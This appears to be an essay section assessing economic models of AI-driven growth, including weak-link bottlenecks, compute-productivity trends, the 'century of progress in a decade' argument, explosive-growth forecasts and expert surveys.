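The economic counterpart of a slow step is a weak link, an essential task that limits what the whole economy can produce. As other tasks get cheaper, the weak link takes up a growing share of all spending. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same. If those tasks made up a share c of all costs, output grows by a factor of

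(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula is Amdahl's law with an infinitely fast part. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the gains smaller still.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of costs | Gain in output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything software does now | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
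| Half of all the work people do | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

These figures leave out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes a similar calculation in which the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by another 1 / (1 − c). At σ = 0.3, automating a third of the economy would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. This assumes that former accountants would be as productive as other workers when they become nurses or electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two.

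Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines take over more tasks, including those in research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the past seventy years, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. But if people must always do even a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

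Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve machines at all tasks at once, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever holds them back. The model also leaves out self-improving AI and digital workers who add to the labour supply. These omissions are serious, though Coey offers no alternative model to show how much they matter. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones present the work, expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result.

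### Computers in the productivity record

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Computers have nevertheless contributed a good deal. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites studies that credit information technology with more than a third of productivity growth since 1974. Earlier studies credit it with nearly all the late-1990s gains in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and equipment can't explain.

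Fast progress in chips has not guaranteed fast productivity growth, though. US output per hour of work grew by almost 3% a year from the Second World War to the early 1970s, then at about half that rate until the mid-1990s, even though Moore's law held throughout the slowdown. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth recovered for about a decade and slowed again after about 2005. Clock speeds levelled off at the same time, so slower progress in computers may have contributed to this second slowdown, but it can't explain the weak growth of the 1970s and 1980s.

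One reason is that computers are a small part of the economy. Economists estimate an input's contribution to economic growth by multiplying its growth rate by its share of income. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of US business income peaked at 4.3% around 2000 and is now 3%. If spending stays constant and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a 3% share adds about one percentage point to annual growth. If computing power per dollar doubled every two months instead, the same calculation would give more than 12 points a year.

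But this works only while computers keep earning their 3%, which requires people to keep finding new uses for them. If companies just did the same tasks with more and more computing power, the extra power would soon be worth very little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure is shaky, because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over by each date. If tasks were really automated half as fast as they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

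### What ten times the computing power achieves

Thompson and colleagues also examined particular fields, comparing the computing power that people used with the results they got.

| Field | Gain that goes with ten times the computing power | Variation in results that computing power explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day temperature forecasts in the US | Average error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
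| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Predicting the structure of proteins | 6.7 points more on a 100-point scale | 87% | 5 |

Thorstad cites this study as evidence that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The computers of the US weather agency became almost a trillion times as powerful between 1956 and 2017, and the average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. On this trend, a further millionfold increase in computing power would reduce the error to about 1 degree, which would be very useful, but few people would call it an explosion in weather forecasting.

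Slower progress in chips affects such fields directly. A tenfold increase in computing power at constant cost takes 6.6 years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years, but 40 years if it doubles every twelve. Oil companies are in a harder position because they drill the easy wells first. With unchanged computing power, BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year, so it would have to roughly double its computing power every year to keep the rate steady.

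These percentages probably overstate what computing contributed. Computing power grew throughout the period, so the percentages also include the effects of anything else that improved steadily, such as weather satellites and forecasting methods. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have run experiments showing that more computing causes better results. Those experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but not that it explains 94% of the improvement. The oil result comes from only one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or unreliable.

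A new method can also break the trend between computing power and results, and AI might find many such methods. The trend describes the methods people have used so far, so it doesn't limit what a better one could achieve.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the past century had gone at that pace, people would have made the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925 and walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

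The argument starts with the amount of research being done. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the efficiency of running AI models improves about tenfold a year, while the compute available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Together, these make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, about 600 times the human growth rate. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

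To work out how much effort a century in a decade requires, they use an equation for technology in general:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, progress that is ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the effort. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over the decade, it has to increase by a factor of

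21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a software explosion. After AI matches human researchers, research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. By their equation, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold each year.

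This argument depends little on better chips. In the conservative scenario, additional compute contributes a factor of 1,000 and more efficient AI contributes a factor of 10,000. Even if compute never grew, the gain from efficiency alone would exceed the required factor of 620. But AI efficiency would have to keep improving 2.5-fold a year for ten years on fixed hardware, and past efficiency gains may have depended partly on growing compute.

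MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also takes laboratories, equipment and time, so they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They support this increase with a model that gives thinking a weight of 70%, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs the remaining 30%. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between the two, so enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments.

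The conclusion changes if the elasticity is lower. Under the weak-link formula, with a 70% share and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort only 3.3-fold. After allowing for duplicated work, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast would require an elasticity above about 0.7, even before ideas get harder to find. More laboratories would raise these limits, but people or robots would have to build them.

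MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a model, from the economist Phil Trammell, in which research gradually runs out of work that can be done in parallel. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, again before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the result is no longer clearly a century of progress in a decade.

Their best reply is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiment, reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is an impressive example of AI replacing slow experiments. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a year of its output would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of work with laboratory methods. However, drug developers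 also need to know how a protein interacts with other molecules, and then they still have to test the drug in people.

They add that progress need not be equally fast in every field, since rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise the average. But a field's share of the economy tends to shrink as its products get cheaper. They themselves give the example of farming, which now produces less than 1% of US GDP after enormous gains in productivity. If mathematics made a century's progress in a decade while medicine and energy advanced at their normal pace, that would hardly be an explosion in technology in general.

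### Could the economy grow by 30% a year?

Erdil and Besiroglu examine whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. That is about ten times the growth typical of rich countries. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth at about even by the end of this century, and they give three arguments for it:

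- **Output could pay for more workers.** Higher spending can't quickly produce more people, but it can produce more machines. If machines do all the work, including research, growth accelerates when doubling the machines raises output by more than about 60%. This threshold is below 100% because research also improves the machines. It uses an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, of 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.
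- **Digital workers could multiply without any new technology.** If people invest 20% of their income, output grows by more than 30% a year once an AI system that replaces a worker costs less than about $15,000.
- **Automation could bring a very large one-off gain.** If AI takes over 90% of tasks with practically unlimited capacity and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Spread over ten years, that is 58% a year. Spread over twenty, it is 26%, which falls short of the definition.

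Chip prices matter most for the argument about digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if the human brain does 10^15 operations a second, matching its computing power would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, which is right at the threshold. If it does 10^16, which they treat as a high but possible estimate, the cost is $150,000 and has to fall tenfold. As with weather forecasting, that could take 6.6 years or 40, depending on how fast chips improve. More efficient software could shorten that time. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, which digital workers would need for physical jobs.

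Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but is unlikely to prevent it, because governments would give up enormous wealth and military power by holding AI back. They compare this with England's attempts to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. Smugglers took machines and blueprints out of the country from the 1780s despite export bans, which England had repealed by the 1840s. But those bans did not restrict the use of machines in English mills. Rules on new drugs, power plants and aircraft apply at home and have lasted for decades, so they are more likely to slow AI's effect on technology than the export bans were to stop the spread of machinery.

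Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that many objections, such as those about scarce land or energy, don't specify how much growth the bottleneck would still allow. The complaint is reasonable, but an unmeasured limit could still be low. Jones and Tonetti have since quantified one such objection. In their model, an economy with every task automated would grow explosively, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue. The two pairs disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate and how much the economy can grow before then.

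### What researchers and economists expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of these, 299 assessed an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, feedback would, in less than five years, "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent chose the range from 41% to 60% for the probability that this argument was broadly correct.

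In answer to other questions, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80% chance within thirty years. All these medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, despite the great advances in AI between the surveys.

The results are weak evidence about the step from AI to other technologies. The argument assumes that AI already does nearly all research and development, which presumably includes much of the laboratory work. Only 15% of the people invited took part, and wording had large effects. The combined forecast put the chance that machines could outperform people at every task at 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could do every occupation didn't reach 50% until 2116. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023.

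A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found much lower expectations for economic growth. It questioned economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records. In the fastest of its three scenarios, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, the experts expected the US economy to grow by only about 4% a year, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecasts.

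The two surveys don't directly contradict each other. GDP can grow slowly while some technologies advance quickly, and the scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it. But the gap between 4% and 30% is still large. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve.
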